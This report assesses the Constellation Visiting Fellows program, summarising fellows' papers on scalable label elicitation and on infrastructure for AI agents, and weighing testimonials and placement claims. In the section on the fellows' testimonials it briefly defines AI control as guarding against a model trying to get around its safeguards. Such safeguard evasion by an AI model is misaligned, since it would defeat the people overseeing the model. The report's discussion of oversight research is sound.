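In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between accurate labels from experts and cheaper labels that are wrong more often. A label is the answer attached to an example. Labels are needed when, for instance, a company wants a model to judge something difficult, such as whether a piece of software has a security flaw. The model may have picked up most of the relevant knowledge in its original training, but it still needs labeled examples before it will reliably report what it knows.

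Mallen and Belrose set imaginary prices of $1 for a good label and 10 cents for a weak one. The good labels were the correct answers from existing datasets, and a small language model produced the weak ones. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on good ones, and tested it on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks.

The best mix of weak and good labels depended on the budget. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because good ones were too expensive to buy in useful numbers. With $256 or $512, it was best to buy some of each, and with $1,024 or more, only good labels. The first weak labels improved the model a lot, but each additional one helped less, until it made sense to pay ten times as much for a correct label.

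With a budget of $257, the best mix of labels was about 90% weak and produced a model that averaged 77% accuracy across three tasks. The weak labels used only about half the money. Spending $4,097, all on good labels, raised the average to 87%. Mallen and Belrose also found that putting two worked examples in the prompt could raise accuracy by up to five percentage points without increasing the budget.

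Mixing good and weak labels may be less useful for more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini needed only 10 good labels to score 92% on a broad knowledge test, which left nothing for weak labels to add. Mallen and Belrose tested only yes-or-no questions, and they weren't sure how closely these resembled the problems that challenge human experts.

This paper shows some sign of the office's influence. Mallen and Belrose thanked Redwood's Buck Shlegeris for early feedback, and they adopted an approach he had argued for in July 2024, which treats supervising AI as a problem of reducing costs. Constellation hopes for this sort of contact, but Shlegeris could have given the same feedback by email, and Mallen and Belrose had already worked together on a related problem. They also thanked Open Philanthropy, Constellation's largest known funder, for financial support, so it was funding both a fellow's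 research and the center that hosted him.

### Chan's paper on infrastructure for agents

Most research on making AI agents safe tries to change the agents, for example by training them to follow instructions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents also need technical systems and shared rules around them, just as road safety depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driving lessons.

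They proposed nine kinds of infrastructure with three purposes. Some would connect an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a license plate connects a car to its owner. This could make scams easier to trace, and an authorized body could keep the owner's identity confidential to give users some privacy. Others would shape how agents deal with people and with each other. For example, an oversight layer would let a user step in before an agent did something risky, and a commitment device would hold two agents to a deal. The rest would help after something went wrong, by letting people and agents report incidents or by reversing an agent's actions.

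Chan and colleagues discussed several ways this could fail. If bad transactions were easy to reverse, developers and users might become careless, because somebody else would bear the cost of their mistakes. One remedy they suggested was making users buy insurance before they could reverse anything. Saxena studied insurance in the same fellowship program, but she isn't among the 16 people they thanked for feedback and discussion.

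Another danger is that everyone adopts a bad standard and then can't easily leave it. The internet's routing system has this problem, because it lets any network advertise a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A more secure version of the system exists, but network operators have been slow to adopt it.

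The paper is a research agenda, and Chan and colleagues didn't build or test the systems they proposed. They declined to rank them, but pointed out that oversight layers and tools for reversing actions would be useful even if few people adopted them, whereas a common language for agents works only if both sides use it.

Constellation described Chan's project as outlining infrastructure for reliable and trustworthy agents, which fits this paper almost exactly. But Chan had published two papers on narrower parts of the idea by June 2024, and none of this paper's eight authors gave an affiliation in Berkeley. The fellowship may have given him time to develop the project and people to discuss it with, as the program promises. It's much less likely that the project or the team originated at Constellation.

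### What Mallen and Jenner credit to the fellowship

In a testimonial Constellation published, Mallen says that without the program he probably wouldn't have moved to the area long-term or gotten a job at Redwood, at least not within the following year. This is the best public evidence that the fellowship changed anything, because Mallen says what he thinks would have happened otherwise. His account is plausible, since a stay of several months gives a researcher and a possible employer plenty of time to get to know each other.

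Still, Mallen was already an AI safety researcher, so the field gained the difference between his work at Redwood and the work he would have done elsewhere. EleutherAI also lost a researcher when he left. He acknowledges that he might have made the same move later. If so, the program brought it forward by a year or more, which could be valuable in a field that changes this quickly but is a smaller gain than a whole career of work.

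Jenner says the fellowship was "tremendously helpful" in refining his views and making him a better researcher, and that he learned of ideas there that later became highly influential. He doesn't say what would have happened without it. As a doctoral student at Berkeley supervised by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher, he might have met many of the same people anyway.

Mallen and Jenner now both work on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even when a model is trying to get around its safeguards. Redwood did much of the early research on control, so the people they met at Constellation may have influenced their choice. Two cases can't establish this, especially since control was attracting researchers elsewhere too. Even if Constellation did influence them, an outsider can't tell whether they heard good arguments or felt the pressure to conform that some members reported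 in 2023.

Constellation's other testimonials are less relevant. Felix Binder, a research scientist at Meta, credits Astra and the wider Constellation community with helping him move from cognitive science into AI safety. Gabe Wu of OpenAI describes four weeks in which he learned more than ever before, which sounds more like a bootcamp than a fellowship of at least three months. Sevilla praises the lunch conversations but doesn't mention any effect on his work.

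### Why success stories can't show the average effect

The program's counterfactual effect on a fellow is the difference between what they went on to do and what they would have done without the fellowship. An estimate of the average effect would have to cover every fellow, including those who made no useful contacts or lost time moving to Berkeley and back.

Testimonials can't provide this average, because Constellation chooses which ones to publish and has reason to choose the most enthusiastic. Two former fellows credit the program with changing their careers or views, out of more than 100 fellows in 2024 alone. Constellation could find two such people whether most fellows benefited greatly or nearly all the others gained little.

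Fellows' later achievements are hard to credit to the program, because Constellation selects people who already work full-time on AI safety and usually have funding, and such people tend to do well wherever they are. Sevilla, for example, was running Epoch AI before his fellowship and still runs it. In a hypothetical group of 100 fellows, if 60 published an important paper within a year of leaving but 55 of them would have done so anyway, the program would be responsible for only five of the 60.

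Constellation could get a better estimate of the program's effect by comparing fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected, or with people it accepted who couldn't come. It could also choose by lottery among applicants it considered equally good. A year or two later, it could ask both groups about their jobs, collaborators and research. With only about 25 fellows a quarter, it would need several cohorts to detect anything but a large effect. The comparison would also miss benefits to the office's regular users, who may learn as much from a fellow as the fellow learns from them.

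### Placement figures from other programs

Constellation has published more impressive numbers for other programs. In an advertisement for Astra, it reported that over 80% of the first cohort had moved into full-time roles at leading AI safety organizations. The forum user bruce, announcing a later round, gave the figure as 80%. Constellation had planned for around 20 fellows in that cohort, so this probably means 16 or 17 people.

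The same measure would be useless for visiting fellows, because they already work full-time on AI safety when they apply and nearly all would count as successes from the start. Even for Astra, the figure doesn't show how many of these people would have found AI safety jobs anyway.

The more than 15 past participants mentioned in *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program* can't include any visiting fellows either, because the first fellows hadn't yet arrived. A later job advertisement, Constellation's *Programs Team Manager*, says that MLAB had 75 participants and that over 20% of graduates went on to full-time AI safety roles at top organizations. Twenty percent of 75 is 15, so the two figures may mostly describe the same people.

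Constellation made its vaguest claim in the 2025 call, *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation*, where it said that "dozens of participants in past Constellation programs" had gone on to safety-focused roles at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Some visiting fellows may be among them, and Mallen presumably is, but Constellation doesn't break the number down by program.

Constellation says on its research page that some papers exist only because their authors met at the center. The page features four papers, including one on how language models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, but Constellation doesn't say which of them began with such a meeting or whether any of the authors were visiting fellows.

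### Unpublished evaluations

Neither Constellation nor Coefficient Giving has published a survey or evaluation of the Visiting Fellows program. Constellation probably has some internal evidence. It expected its programs team manager to track outcomes "with epistemic rigor" and to consider whether the chosen measures captured real-world effects. According to Built In, it was also hiring someone in 2026 to measure members' experience and the impact of its programs through user research and quantitative analysis.

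Constellation tells donors on its fundraising page that many researchers report doing better research, or even changing direction, because of collaboration at the center. It doesn't say how many researchers reported this, how many it asked, or whether any of them were visiting fellows.
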